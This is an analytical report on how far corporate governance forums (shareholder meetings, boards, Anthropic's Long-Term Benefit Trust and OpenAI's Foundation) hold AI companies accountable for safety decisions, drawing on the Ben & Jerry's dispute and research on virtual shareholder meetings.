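# How much accountability corporate governance forums provide for AI companies

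## What a governance forum is and what makes it accountable

Corporate governance is the set of rules and bodies through which the people who run a company answer to its owners and, in some cases, to others. A governance forum is a formal setting in which they must do so. Most corporate governance takes place in a few such forums: the annual shareholder meeting, the board of directors and its committees, and, at a small number of companies, a nonprofit or trust that chooses directors.

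Companies that develop advanced AI have the same forums as a bank or a car maker, and two of them, OpenAI and Anthropic, have added others. Managers at AI companies make safety decisions, which are decisions about training, testing, containing, deploying or delaying an AI model because of the harm it could do. That harm could reach people who own no shares in the company, so it matters what outsiders can do in these forums. An outsider is anyone who is not a manager, employee or director of the company, including ordinary shareholders and the public.

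### Owners, directors and managers

Shareholders own a company's shares but do not run the company. They elect a board of directors. The board picks the chief executive and oversees the senior managers, who hire everyone else and make the daily decisions. Most strategic and operational choices stay with the board and management, according to *Reason for an Annual Meeting?*, a guide from Glass Lewis, a firm that advises investors on how to vote. Releasing an AI model is normally one of those choices, so shareholders don't vote on it.

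Only stockholders can elect directors, remove them, or sue them for failing in their legal duties. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, described these rights in 2023 when it explained its own structure. It concluded that all the key mechanisms of accountability in corporate law push directors to put stockholders' financial interests first.

A board usually combines one or more executives with independent directors, who do not work for the company and have no business tie to it that would compromise their judgment. Much of the detailed work goes to committees, small groups of directors that each handle one subject, such as the audit or executive pay. Some boards also admit non-voting observers. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher whom the OpenAI Foundation appointed to its board in 2026, is an observer on the board of OpenAI's for-profit company. Boards and committees meet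 in private.

A company whose shares do not trade on an exchange answers to even fewer people. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) describes how venture capital firms that buy stakes in startups usually insist on board seats and on preferred shares, which carry extra rights. Through the board, they can influence who runs the company, what it spends and whether to sell it. The board still answers to the stockholders, but these firms often hold most of the votes.

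### The annual meeting

US state law requires public companies to hold a shareholder meeting every year. According to *Prepping for Proxy Season*, a guide from FINRA, the body that oversees US stockbrokers, shareholders typically elect directors, approve the choice of auditor, cast a non-binding vote on executives' pay, and vote on share-based pay plans and any shareholder proposals. A shareholder proposal is a resolution that a shareholder puts on the ballot, and it is usually advisory, so the board may decline to act even if it passes. Most proposals fail, though FINRA adds that those with significant support across industries can change how companies behave. A question about AI safety would normally reach the ballot as a shareholder proposal.

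The company sets a record date, usually 10 to 60 days before the meeting, and only those who own shares on that date may vote. They receive a proxy statement, which describes the board candidates, the pay of the top executives and the proposals. Most then vote by proxy, which *Spotlight on Proxy Matters*, from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), defines as a written authorization for someone else, often a member of management, to cast the votes as the shareholder instructs. FINRA puts turnout at around 90 percent among institutions such as pension funds and at between a quarter and a third among individual investors, so large funds often decide the result.

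Director elections can give shareholders less power than they appear to. Some companies use plurality voting, under which the candidate with the most votes wins. Most candidates run unopposed, so a single vote is enough to elect them, and shareholders who object can only withhold their support. The SEC notes that a large withheld vote can still sometimes influence the board's later choice of nominees. Under majority voting, a candidate needs more than half of the votes.

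The finance scholar Miriam Schwartz-Ziv (2021) describes up to three parts of a shareholder meeting in *How Shifting from In-Person to Virtual-Only Shareholder Meetings Affects Shareholders' Voice*. Only the presentation of proposals is mandatory. Shareholders who have submitted a proposal usually present it themselves or send a representative, and the company typically announces preliminary voting results. Many companies add a business update, in which managers review recent developments and performance. There may then be a question session, in which managers and possibly directors answer. Shareholders line up at a microphone to ask questions at an in-person meeting, but at a virtual-only meeting they usually type them into a box that only the company can read.

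Most votes arrive before the meeting, so the company already knows how much support each director and proposal has when the questions begin. Even a revealing answer comes too late to influence most of the votes at that meeting.

US law does not require the question session, although the law in Germany, Australia and Belgium does. American companies hold one by custom, and Schwartz-Ziv points out that some of those that skipped or limited it have faced harsh criticism, as Home Depot did in 2006. However, Nasdaq requires companies to give shareholders the opportunity to discuss company affairs with management at the annual meeting, according to the law firm Cooley's *SEC approves Nasdaq rule amendments regarding annual meetings*. Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft trade on Nasdaq, and SpaceX and Anthropic chose it for their listings. Nasdaq put this wording into the third amendment of its proposal,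 according to a notice from the SEC (2006). The standard is loose, because it sets no minimum time or number of questions.

### Unequal votes and mission guardians

By default, one share carries one vote. Some companies issue several classes of shares with different voting power, which lets founders sell a large part of the company and keep control of it. At SpaceX, for instance, Class A shares carry one vote each and Class B shares carry ten, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which a company files before it first sells shares to the public. A listed company is a controlled company if one person or group holds more than half the votes for directors. Its other shareholders can still vote and attend meetings, but the controlling person or group can decide most results. Nasdaq exempts controlled companies from some of its governance rules, and SpaceX told investors that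 it would use those exemptions.

Another variation is the public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of those affected by the company's conduct, and a stated public purpose. Anthropic and OpenAI Group, the for-profit company that runs OpenAI's business, are both PBCs. Anthropic's stated purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. But the directors' duty to consider the public does not create a forum where the public can hold them accountable. As Anthropic noted in 2023, the PBC form lets directors weigh public interests but does not make them directly accountable to anyone except stockholders.

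Both companies have tried to fill that gap with what can be called a mission guardian, a person or body that can put the company's stated mission above its investors' wishes. OpenAI's guardian is its nonprofit parent, the OpenAI Foundation, which has no shareholders. The Foundation appoints every director of OpenAI Group and can replace them at any time, as OpenAI's *Our structure* explains. The Foundation's board also has a Safety and Security Committee (SSC), which oversees safety across all of OpenAI. The SSC can halt a model's release, according to a statement by Delaware's attorney general quoted in Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*.

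Anthropic uses a purpose trust, which holds property to pursue an aim rather than to benefit particular people, as an ordinary trust does. The Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), a body of trustees with no financial interest in the company, holds a special class of Anthropic stock with no economic value. That stock lets the trustees elect a majority of the directors, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Anthropic's board chose the first trustees, and under the 2023 design the trustees elect their successors.

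### Accountability and its four tests

Mark Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has an obligation to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens was writing about European Union institutions, but the definition applies to companies with little difficulty. People often use the word more loosely to mean openness or good behaviour, which makes it hard to say whether a given company is accountable.

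Each part of Bovens's definition excludes something that people often call accountability. Publishing a report is transparency, which may give a forum the facts it needs but involves no particular body that examines them. Consulting people before a decision is participation, which Bovens also excludes because those consulted cannot demand a justification afterwards or impose consequences. An account that the actor gives only when it chooses to does not qualify either, because the actor must feel obliged to give it.

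Scholars disagree about whether the last element, consequences, is necessary. Some hold that reporting, justifying and debating are enough. Bovens sides with those who think that sanctions must at least be possible, because otherwise the actor is only supplying information without commitment. A forum that has never punished anyone can still hold an actor to account, provided that sanctions are possible. He defines consequences broadly, to include fines, vetoes over decisions, forced resignations, and the bad publicity of having to explain oneself in front of television cameras. The forum also does not have to act alone. For example, an ombudsman who cannot punish an agency can expose it, and parliament can then put pressure on the minister.

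His account becomes four tests here:

- Access: who may take part in the forum.
- Information: what the participants learn about the decision.
- Questioning: whether they can ask about it and get answers.
- Consequences: whether they can change the decision.

Access is an addition to Bovens's account. He mostly starts from a forum whose membership nobody disputes, such as a parliament or a court, while at a company the membership is a large part of the problem. The test of consequences is also stricter than his, because he would accept embarrassment alone, while here it counts only if it changes what the company does. Bovens treats accountability as something that happens after the fact, but AI models call for a stricter standard. A forum that hears about a release three months later can punish the people responsible or influence the next release, but only a forum that knows beforehand can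 stop the first one.

To illustrate these tests, suppose a listed AI developer releases a model in March, three weeks before its staff finish testing whether the model can help people build weapons. The company holds its annual meeting in June, and a retired teacher who owns twenty shares wants to know why it did not wait.

She passes the test of access because she owned shares on the record date, though she holds them through a broker and has to ask the broker for the right to attend. Her neighbour cannot attend because he owns no shares, even though a misused model would put him in just as much danger.

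She has poor access to information. The proxy statement covered the directors' careers and the executives' pay but not testing dates. She knows about the unfinished tests only because a newspaper reported them.

At the meeting, she asks her question at the microphone. The chair replies that the company takes safety very seriously and followed its published policy, then calls on the next person. She still does not know who approved the release or which tests were incomplete. This exchange comes close to failing the test of questioning, because the company has not justified anything.

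Suppose instead that the chair had admitted that managers overruled the testers. Most shareholders would already have voted. The teacher could vote against the directors responsible, submit a proposal for next year's ballot, or sell her twenty shares, but the model would stay on the market whichever she chose. If the company's founder held 60 percent of the votes, all the other shareholders together could not remove any director. Newspapers might report the admission, which might make the managers wait next time. Bovens would count the bad press itself as a consequence, but in this report it counts only if the managers do wait.

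An independent director on the board's safety committee could ask the same question in February. She can demand the test results and keep asking until she gets a proper answer. If the answer is poor, she can press the full board to delay the release or even dismiss the chief executive. Her committee does well on information, questioning and consequences, but it admits no outsiders, so the teacher and her neighbour would probably never learn that the conversation had taken place.

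### Which company has which forum

Two of the developers covered here went public only in 2026. xAI, the maker of the Grok models, is now part of Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX, which listed in June, according to the newsletter writer Michael Parekh in *AI* (2026). Musk has said that special committees at SpaceX and Tesla are working out details of a possible all-stock merger, according to Sriram and Roy in *Tesla shareholders set to meet as SpaceX merger talks loom* (2026). Anthropic listed in November and was on course to become the most valuable public benefit corporation, according to The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026). OpenAI is still private, and Parekh expects it to list in 2027.

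| Company | Status in early December 2026 | Forums | Who can take part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta, Microsoft | Listed | Annual meeting | People who own shares on the record date; only voting shares carry a vote |
| | | Board and committees | Directors |
| SpaceX, including xAI | Listed since June 2026; in merger talks with Tesla | Annual meeting | People who own shares on the record date; Class B holders elect most of the board |
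| | | Board and committees | Directors |
| OpenAI | Private | OpenAI Foundation board and its SSC | Foundation directors |
| | | OpenAI Group board | Directors whom the Foundation appoints, and non-voting observers |
| Anthropic | Listed since November 2026 | Annual meeting | People who own shares on the record date; Class A shares carry one vote each, and a company that the founders own holds 50.1 percent of the general vote |
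| | | Board and committees | Directors, most of whom the LTBT elects |
| | | LTBT | Trustees |

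## Three views of what the forums achieve

People who study AI companies disagree about whether these forums can check a safety decision. Anthropic and its lawyers expect a small group of well-informed guardians to do better than scattered shareholders. Sceptics say the guardians depend on the people they ought to be checking. Two legal scholars at Harvard worry instead that guardians nobody can remove may do serious damage.

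### The case for informed guardians

In 2023 Anthropic argued that the larger a company's externalities are, the less ordinary corporate governance will serve the public. Externalities are effects on people who have no agreement with the company, such as those harmed downstream when a factory pollutes a river. Customers, workers and suppliers can bargain over terms and refuse a bad offer, but the people downstream have no say. Anthropic thought AI's externalities could be larger than any before, ranging from national security risks to threats to humanity, and that laws had not kept up.

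Caution costs shareholders money. Brian Israel, Anthropic's general counsel, told TIME in 2024 that a company gains a clear economic advantage from each extra week with the best model on the market. But the company's safety researchers grow more confident in a model the longer they test it.

Being a public benefit corporation (PBC) does not resolve this conflict. Anthropic's general counsel called the form "a flexibility, not a mandate" and knew of no way for the public to sue, though he thought it would make it harder for shareholders to sue a board that put safety first. The form therefore protects boards that choose to be cautious but does not make other boards act more carefully.

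Many shareholders care about more than money, but they often won't hold a company to its social commitments. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, summarizes the explanation given by the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales. Suppose a bidder offers a high price for a company and plans to raise its profits by making it more harmful. Each shareholder owns so little that her choice will almost certainly not decide the outcome, so she feels little responsibility and takes the money, even if she would rather the company not change. Managers who want to keep control expect such bids and make the same harmful changes first. Many directors also believe, wrongly in Hart and Zingales's view, that they have a legal duty to maximize shareholder value. Hart and Zingales call the resulting gradual loss of a company's social commitments amoral drift.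 Their remedies all move power away from ordinary shareholders, for example by giving it to a board modelled on a charitable foundation.

The LTBT is one of these remedies. Directors tend to listen to whoever can elect and remove them, so Anthropic gave that power to people with no financial interest in the company. It described the trust as "a different kind of stockholder" and expected the trustees to concern themselves with extreme events, not interfere in everyday business. They could, for instance, make sure managers had reason to test future models for catastrophic risks instead of rushing to be first to market.

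Guardians can also learn things that shareholders can't. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, describes the arrangement they helped design as Anthropic's outside counsel. The trustees may request any information or resources reasonably appropriate to the trust's purpose. The company may refuse in some cases, such as to protect confidential customer information or to avoid an expense that clearly outweighs the benefit. The trustees also receive advance notice of certain major board actions. The right to information doesn't specifically mention safety tests, but it seems broad enough to cover them. The teacher with twenty shares learned about the unfinished tests from a newspaper, but a trustee could have asked for the results before the release.

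A company could not easily give shareholders the same access as trustees. A few trustees can read a test report in confidence, but sending it to every shareholder amounts to publishing it, which is dangerous if the report explains how a model might help someone build a weapon.

Older companies with similar owners provide some evidence. Foundations control many firms in Europe, and the research that *Amoral Drift* reviews found these firms fairly profitable and apparently good for society. Some separation between the foundation's directors and the firm's managers seems to help. Other studies suggest that such firms do best when the foundation's directors think of themselves as virtual owners. *Amoral Drift* argues that Anthropic's trustees probably won't, because they serve one-year terms and two of the first five had already left without being replaced. Morley and colleagues defend the short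 terms because they let trustees re-evaluate one another often.

The best reply to these arguments is that a right to ask for information doesn't oblige anyone to ask for it or to act on the answer. The trustees' main power is to replace directors, which is a slow way to stop a release. Even the directors they choose owe legal duties to stockholders, as Anthropic's general counsel pointed out, and TIME concluded that those directors would face much the same incentives as the rest of the board. Anthropic called the trust an experiment that it was not yet ready to recommend to others.

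### Who controls the guardians

Sceptics look at who appoints the guardians and who can sue them for negligence. Anthropic's board picked the first trustees, and the trustees must consult the company's directors and chief executive before appointing new ones. A purpose trust has no beneficiaries who could sue, so its creator has to name somebody else to enforce it. According to Morley and colleagues, the LTBT's enforcers are the company and groups of stockholders who have held enough of its equity for long enough. *Amoral Drift* points out that stockholders might sue trustees who hurt the company but would be unlikely to sue trustees who let it pursue a dangerous and profitable strategy.

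Stockholders also have a stronger power: a large enough supermajority can change the trust without the trustees' consent. Anthropic presents this as a failsafe in case an untested design goes wrong. Sceptics worry that it can influence trustees even if stockholders never use it, because trustees who expect to lose their position over a decision may never make it. If years passed without conflict, an outsider could not tell whether the trustees agreed with management or feared the stockholders. When the Harvard scholars Fried and Reiter examined the arrangement in May 2026, Anthropic had published neither the trust agreement nor the size of the supermajority. That secrecy is a reason for doubt, since a company with a strong agreement would benefit from showing it.

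Anthropic's general counsel responded to one version of this worry in 2024, saying that Amazon and Google, which had invested about $6 billion in the company, held no voting shares and so could not help rewrite the trust.

However, an investor or employee can have great leverage without a vote. *Amoral Drift* argues that OpenAI and Anthropic built defences against the wrong people. AI startups need scarce engineers and huge amounts of computing power, and they pay partly in shares because they can't afford to pay entirely in cash. Employees who receive only a salary usually prefer a stable employer, and suppliers awaiting payment prefer a stable customer, but shares that could multiply in value give both a reason to favour riskier and more profitable strategies. These employees and suppliers, whom the chapter calls superstakeholders, can also cripple the company by leaving, which an ordinary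 shareholder cannot do.

Its main example is OpenAI, where the nonprofit board fired Sam Altman in November 2023 and reinstated him within days, after most of the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft. A few months later, a sale of employees' shares valued the company at $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before. Altman had once said that OpenAI's work would be effectively paralysed if Microsoft cut off its servers.

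The chapter's theory depends on the staff's motives, which by its own account it can only guess at. Superstakeholders push a company towards profit only if most of them value their shares above its mission. Employees who care about safety can make the same threat. Jan Leike, who helped to lead OpenAI's safety work, resigned in May 2024, complaining that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and joined Anthropic. A hundred such resignations at once might well stop a reckless release.

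*Amoral Drift* considers two ways to change those motives. The first is for a company to grant its staff more shares if it meets safety goals and fewer if accidents happen. But someone would have to measure safety, and a board that had itself drifted would be a poor choice. Share awards also usually pay out after about three years, while some dangers may take much longer to appear. The second way is to borrow money and pay staff and suppliers in cash. The company might issue bonds that it doesn't have to repay if it meets its social goals, or cheap debt that turns into shares if the founders abandon the mission. The obstacle is finding enough lenders willing to accept those terms. The chapter ends by advising citizens who think AI seriously threatens society not to leave the problem to private arrangements.

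Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, who sat on OpenAI's nonprofit board and voted to fire Altman, came to a similar conclusion from experience. In a 2024 article for The Economist, quoted by TIME, they praised some companies' genuine efforts but warned that "without external oversight, this kind of self-regulation will end up unenforceable". They wanted governments to take an active role. Their account is not neutral, because they were parties to the dispute. But they lost that dispute despite having more formal power over their company than any Anthropic trustee has.

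The sceptics are probably right that no guardian at an AI company will be fully independent. A company that needs billions of dollars has to persuade investors that its trustees will not carelessly lose their money, which may require some power to overrule the trustees. A constrained guardian could still be better than none while legislators work on stronger regulation, and people can support both.

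### Guardians who answer to nobody

Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, accept that guardians may do too little but argue that they may also do too much. Much of the paper's evidence comes from the ice cream company Ben & Jerry's. Investors can vote out an ordinary director who makes a ruinous decision, but not guardians who choose their own successors. Nor can a company motivate these guardians with a bonus, because nobody knows how to measure a benefit to humanity. Fried and Reiter call them "agents without principals". They may hurt investors and also set back their own mission, an outcome that Fried and Reiter call "double trouble".

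The two scholars found only three companies that have combined profit-seeking investors with guardians whose mission conflicts sharply with profit: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. Bosch and Patagonia have mission-driven owners but no outside investors. Hershey and the drug maker Novo Nordisk do have investors, but their guardians want much the same thing as the shareholders. The charitable trust that controls Hershey exists to support a school and needs the company's profits to do it, and the foundation behind Novo Nordisk relies on that company's profits to pay for medical research.

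Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded Ben & Jerry's in Vermont in 1978. By 1999 its shares had lost nearly half of their peak value, and the consumer goods group Unilever bought the company in 2000. To close the deal, Unilever agreed to an unusual board on which it filled two of the eleven seats. The other nine went to independent directors, who elected and removed one another. They had primary responsibility for the company's social mission and for the integrity of its brand, and they could block uses of the trademark that they reasonably judged at odds with it. Unilever kept control of finances and operations and chose the chief executive.

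For about twenty years, Unilever and the independent directors settled their disputes in private. The directors seem to have had some success. They say their objections led Unilever to keep a Vermont factory open in 2008.

In July 2021 Ben & Jerry's directors, led by their chair, Anuradha Mittal, moved to end sales in the Israeli-occupied West Bank. The company announced that it would not renew Avi Zinger's licence to make and sell its ice cream in Israel when it expired at the end of 2022. Israeli law forbids a company to refuse customers because of where they live, so leaving the West Bank would in practice have meant leaving Israel as well. The chief executive, a Unilever appointee, added a promise to stay in Israel "through a different arrangement", which the directors publicly disowned.

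The backlash fell mostly on Unilever. At least half a dozen US states ordered their pension funds to sell its securities, and lawsuits followed in Israel and the United States. Its market value fell by almost $10 billion in a very short time. The activist investor Nelson Peltz joined Unilever's board in July 2022, and its chief executive, Alan Jope, announced his retirement two months later. By then Unilever had settled a lawsuit from Zinger by giving him the rights to sell the ice cream in Israel and the West Bank for as long as he wished, so the directors' attempt to end those sales had helped to make them permanent.

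They sued Unilever twice. The first case ended in a settlement in which Unilever promised money for human rights groups and Palestinian almond farmers. In the second, filed in 2024, they accused Unilever of breaking that promise and of censoring the company's statements, including some about Gaza. Unilever denied the accusations. It spun off its ice cream brands in 2025 as The Magnum Ice Cream Company, and new bylaws imposed a nine-year term limit that counted past service, which ended the terms of Mittal and two others. The remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign the new owner's code of conduct, leaving only the two company appointees.

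In August 2026, three months after Fried and Reiter's paper, a federal judge dismissed seven of the ten claims in the second lawsuit and part of an eighth, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026). He held that the independent directors had no right to sue on the company's behalf, even over the appointment and removal of directors. They may still challenge the new eligibility rules and pursue the missed payments. He wrote that the board's powers were "limited and outlined exhaustively" (quoted in Inklebarger, *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry's claims against Unilever*, 2026).

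Fried and Reiter see the same pattern in the attempt to fire Altman. It nearly wiped out OpenAI's investors and ended with Altman back in charge and several of the most safety-minded people gone. Fried and Reiter doubt that either crisis would have happened if investors had appointed the directors.

Fried and Reiter therefore prefer Anthropic's design, in which a supermajority of stockholders can end the arrangement, a power they call a kill switch. It is mainly meant to deter trustees from making unreasonable decisions. Fried and Reiter don't expect investors to use it when humanity is really in danger, partly because investors would fear public criticism and government intervention. They concede that the switch makes the guardians more likely to do too little. They also think that one or two guarded companies can't achieve much, because competitors will quickly take up whatever those companies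 abandon for the sake of safety.

Fried and the sceptics agree on how the kill switch will work. In an interview with Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, Fried predicted that guardians would "back off" from anything that investors strongly disliked. He offered this as a reason to prefer the design, whereas sceptics consider it the central flaw.

### How much the Ben & Jerry's case can prove

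Three companies is a very small sample. Even if it were random, two failures out of three would be consistent with a true failure rate of anywhere from about 9 to 99 percent. It is not random, and counting companies hides that the Ben & Jerry's arrangement worked tolerably for two decades before it broke down. Fried and Reiter acknowledge the small number and do not claim that guardians always fail. Fried also discloses that he has been an expert witness in a private arbitration linked to one of the disputes the paper covers.

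The boycott's harm to Unilever's investors is hard to measure. Unilever published disappointing financial results at about the time the boycott was announced, and the news report that the paper cites for the fall in its shares attributes the fall to commodity prices in its headline. The headline of the report on Jope's departure mentions a "GSK debacle" and the arrival of an activist investor. Gioino puts the loss at $20 billion to $26 billion over the months that followed, but other causes are more likely to have contributed over a longer period. The boycott clearly lost Unilever money and led to lawsuits and a great deal of trouble, but nobody has shown how much of the multibillion-dollar loss it caused.

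Whether the directors failed depends on what their mission was. Fried and Reiter suggest that they may have cared more about taking a stand than about succeeding. Ben Cohen seems to value the stand for its own sake. *Ben & Jerry's legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga* (Wells-Spackman, 2026) reports that he described the dispute as being about whether the company will "continue to take stands that not everybody agrees with". That defence would not work for a trustee responsible for AI safety, who would have failed if the company released a dangerous model despite the trustee's principled protest.

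The case also supports almost the opposite lesson, that the independent directors had too little power. Unilever controlled the chief executive, the website and the money, so it could transfer the Israeli business without them. Its successor then changed the bylaws, and every independent director was soon gone. Fried and Reiter reply that the legality of the change is in dispute and that for more than four years everyone behaved as if the directors could not be removed. That is a fair point about the years of conflict, but the August ruling suggests the directors were weaker than Fried and Reiter assumed. I read the case mainly as a warning against splitting a company's powers between two groups with different aims and no good way to settle their disputes.

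A deeper problem is that accountability to investors does not ensure accountability for safety. Fried and Reiter say explicitly that by accountability to investors they mean investors' ability to replace the guardians. Investors could use that power against the public's interest, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose trustees want to delay a model's release for three months, which would cost shareholders $5 billion. The company's testers put the chance of a disaster at 2 percent if the model is released now, and they think three more months of work would remove the danger. The disaster would do $500 billion of damage, so the expected damage is $10 billion, twice the cost of the delay. But if shareholders would bear only 1 percent of the damage, releasing the model now would cost them an expected $100 million, while waiting would cost them $5 billion. They would have a strong financial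 reason to replace the trustees, even though the trustees made the right decision.

Fried and Reiter's answer, that investors would hold back in a real emergency, works best when the danger is obvious. A 2 percent estimate is easy to dispute, and people with billions of dollars at stake will be tempted to believe a lower one. Investors also have little reason to use the kill switch against trustees who are too lax, though they might use it against trustees who are too cautious.

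They are still right that somebody should be able to remove guardians who are foolish, captured or lazy, but it does not have to be the investors. The attorneys general of California and Delaware can apparently intervene if OpenAI's guardians neglect the mission, although Fried and Reiter doubt that these officials have the will or the means to do it well. The creator of a purpose trust has to name an enforcer, so an AI company could presumably name one whose only interest is safety.

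### The questions that divide the views

Much of this disagreement is about facts. Five questions matter most.

- **Do shareholder meetings yield answers?** The case for guardians assumes that scattered shareholders can find out very little. It would be weaker if executives regularly gave specific answers about testing and releases when shareholders asked.
- **Can shareholders' votes bind the company?** A vote that management can ignore adds little to a good question. If founders hold most of the votes, other investors may also be unable to discipline anyone, whether a director or a guardian.
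- **Do guardians learn of safety decisions in time, and do they act?** The best evidence would be a release that a guardian delayed or changed. A long quiet period proves little, because it would fit guardians who agree with management, guardians who fear investors and guardians who aren't paying attention.
- **Who can remove the guardians, and for what?** Fried and Reiter's remedy assumes that the investors can. If the founders' 50.1 percent of Anthropic's general vote counts towards the supermajority, the kill switch is useless without their consent.
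- **What can outsiders verify?** A committee might block a dangerous model in private, or approve one after a five-minute discussion, and the public would see the same silence. Outsiders need records, testimony or an independent reviewer to tell the difference.

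## What happens to shareholders' questions when meetings go online

A shareholder meeting can check management only if shareholders get their questions answered. Most large American companies now hold the meeting entirely online, where usually only the company can see the questions. In the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, 8.3 percent of annual meetings were virtual-only between July 2017 and the arrival of Covid-19 in March 2020, according to Schwartz-Ziv. The share rose to 85.1 percent over the next year and a half, and was 70.7 percent between September 2021 and June 2023, when companies could meet in person again. Li and Yermack, in *Partisan Politics and Annual Shareholder Meeting Formats*, found a similar jump and only a gradual decline among the 1,500 companies in a broader index.

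Since 2020, Schwartz-Ziv has been studying how the move to online meetings affected shareholders' questions. For her latest revision, *Is Shareholders' Voice Strategically Shaped at Shareholder Meetings* (April 2026), she gathered far more data than she had in 2021 and changed her mind on one point.

### Seven minutes at Warner Music

Schwartz-Ziv opens the 2026 version with Warner Music Group's online annual meeting of 3 March 2026. The meeting lasted 7 minutes and 31 seconds, and no shareholder spoke. It ended after the host announced that "it appears that we have no germane questions". Nobody outside the company can tell whether shareholders submitted no questions or the company decided that the ones they submitted weren't relevant.

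Warner Music Group's shareholders had reason to ask about one director, Val Blavatnik. The company's *Definitive Proxy Statement (DEF 14A)* (2026) disclosed that he had attended half of his board and committee meetings in the past fiscal year, while every other director had attended at least three-quarters. He also works for the company as an adviser to its chief executive, and his father founded Access Industries, the investment firm that controls it. In the same document, the company explained that it had gone online to "expand access to the meeting, improve communications" and lower costs.

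Blavatnik won 99 percent of the votes, according to Warner Music Group's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), filed three days later. But Class B shares carry twenty votes each and account for about 98 percent of all votes. If all Class B votes went to him, about two-thirds of the remaining votes went against him. Someone who heard only that all eleven directors had won would not have known about this opposition.

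### Finding the unanswered questions

A transcript of a virtual-only meeting contains only the questions the company chose to address. To find the others, Schwartz-Ziv asked two veteran shareholder activists, John Chevedden and James McRitchie, to record every question they submitted to virtual-only meetings between 20 March 2020 and 30 June 2021. They submitted 767 questions, and companies addressed 287 of them, or 37.4 percent.

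Most of the questions she reproduces were short and factual. The travel company Booking Holdings addressed eight of nine, including one about how many shareholders had logged in (25 had). The hardware chain Lowe's addressed two of eleven. McDonald's addressed none of seven. One of those seven was about when the board had last met in person, a question that Booking and Lowe's both answered.

The 37.4 percent figure is generous, because a question counts as addressed even if the reply was nearly empty. For example, two replies from Booking counted. When asked to explain a large write-down, the company referred shareholders to its quarterly report, and when asked whether there had been layoffs in 2020, it expressed sympathy for those who were leaving.

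Some questions never reached the company. In the 2020 season, Chevedden and McRitchie tried to submit questions to 89 meetings and failed at 28. Nearly all the failures happened on platforms not run by Broadridge, as Schwartz-Ziv explained in the 2021 version. Broadridge handles electronic voting for almost all US listed companies, so it already knows who owns shares. Its competitors put shareholders through a cumbersome process to prove ownership. "Companies made it incredibly difficult last year to submit questions," Schwartz-Ziv told Fortune (2021). In the 2021 season the two men failed at only 15 of 110 meetings, but the share of their questions that companies addressed barely rose, from 36.4 to 38.5 percent.

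Other shareholders seem to have done slightly better. Schwartz-Ziv estimates that at an average meeting on Broadridge's platform in the 2020 season, shareholders submitted 4.20 questions and companies addressed 1.93, which works out at 46 percent. She gives the overall rate as 42.1 percent in her main text, but in a footnote she identifies that number as Chevedden and McRitchie's own rate on the platform, so she seems to have copied the wrong figure. The 46 percent is also rough, because the 4.20 comes from industry data on 1,494 meetings and the 1.93 from her own count at 782. On either figure, companies left more than half of the questions unaddressed.

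For everything other than ignored questions, she used transcripts and recordings of 2,513 meetings held between July 2017 and June 2023. These were the meetings for which the data provider Thomson Reuters had a full transcript, and many of the companies are much smaller than those in the S&P 500. More than four in five of the meetings were virtual-only, because transcripts of in-person meetings are harder to find. She also built a separate dataset of S&P 500 companies to track meeting formats and for most of her work on share trading.

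### Four ways to limit what shareholders can ask or learn

Schwartz-Ziv studies four voice-limiting methods:

- The company ignores questions that shareholders have submitted. She tracks this only at virtual-only meetings, because a person standing at a microphone is much harder to ignore.
- A company representative reads out the questions. The company can then shorten or soften them, and the shareholder has no chance to object to a weak answer.
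- The company takes only questions about items on the ballot.
- The company announces whether each item passed or failed but not the number of votes. It has to file the exact counts with the SEC within four business days, but by then nobody can ask the chair about a poor result.

When questions are restricted to the ballot, shareholders can usually ask only about items the company put there. In 92.7 percent of the meetings, the ballot had no shareholder proposals, and in 51.1 percent it contained only the standard items: directors, the auditor and executive pay. At a meeting with only those items, a shareholder could not ask why the company had released a model before its staff finished testing it.

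Most votes arrive before the meeting, so companies can see how the vote is going before they choose most of these methods. At Warner Music, for example, online and telephone proxy voting closed at 11:59 p.m. the night before a noon meeting. A company that expects a poor result therefore has time to decide how open the question session will be.

### Companies answer less when shareholders are unhappy

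Companies that ignored a question from Chevedden or McRitchie had faced more opposition. Schwartz-Ziv found that an average of 6.6 percent of votes went against management's candidates for director where the company ignored the question, compared with 3.8 percent where it addressed it. The pattern was similar for the other methods. For instance, average opposition was 8.2 percent at meetings that restricted questions to the ballot and 5.5 percent at meetings that did not.

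She then ran a regression on 632 of the questions to allow for other differences, such as the subject of the question and the company's size, debt and performance. The coefficient on average support for directors was 0.924, so a company with support one standard deviation (7.3 percentage points) higher was about 6.7 percentage points more likely to address a similar question. For an average question, that would raise the chance from 37.4 percent to about 44 percent.

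The result depends on how she measures discontent. Her alternative measure is whether any item on the ballot was in the bottom fifth for support among items of its kind. Discontent measured this way made no significant difference to whether companies addressed a question. It was associated with the other three methods, but the effects were modest. For example, shareholders were 6.1 percentage points less likely to ask their own questions, and companies were 3.7 points less likely to announce exact vote counts.

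Schwartz-Ziv concludes that companies limit questions strategically when they expect a poor vote. They have the opportunity to do so, but she compares different companies, and a board that habitually dismisses shareholders could lose votes and ignore questions for that same reason. Following the same company through years of strong and weak shareholder support would be a better test. She did find that formal governance rules, such as shares with unequal votes, could not explain the pattern for methods other than ignoring questions.

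The discontent in her data is also very mild. Directors received 94.2 percent support on average, and average support fell below half at only two companies. So her results can't show how executives would behave at a meeting where shareholders were furious about a serious accident.

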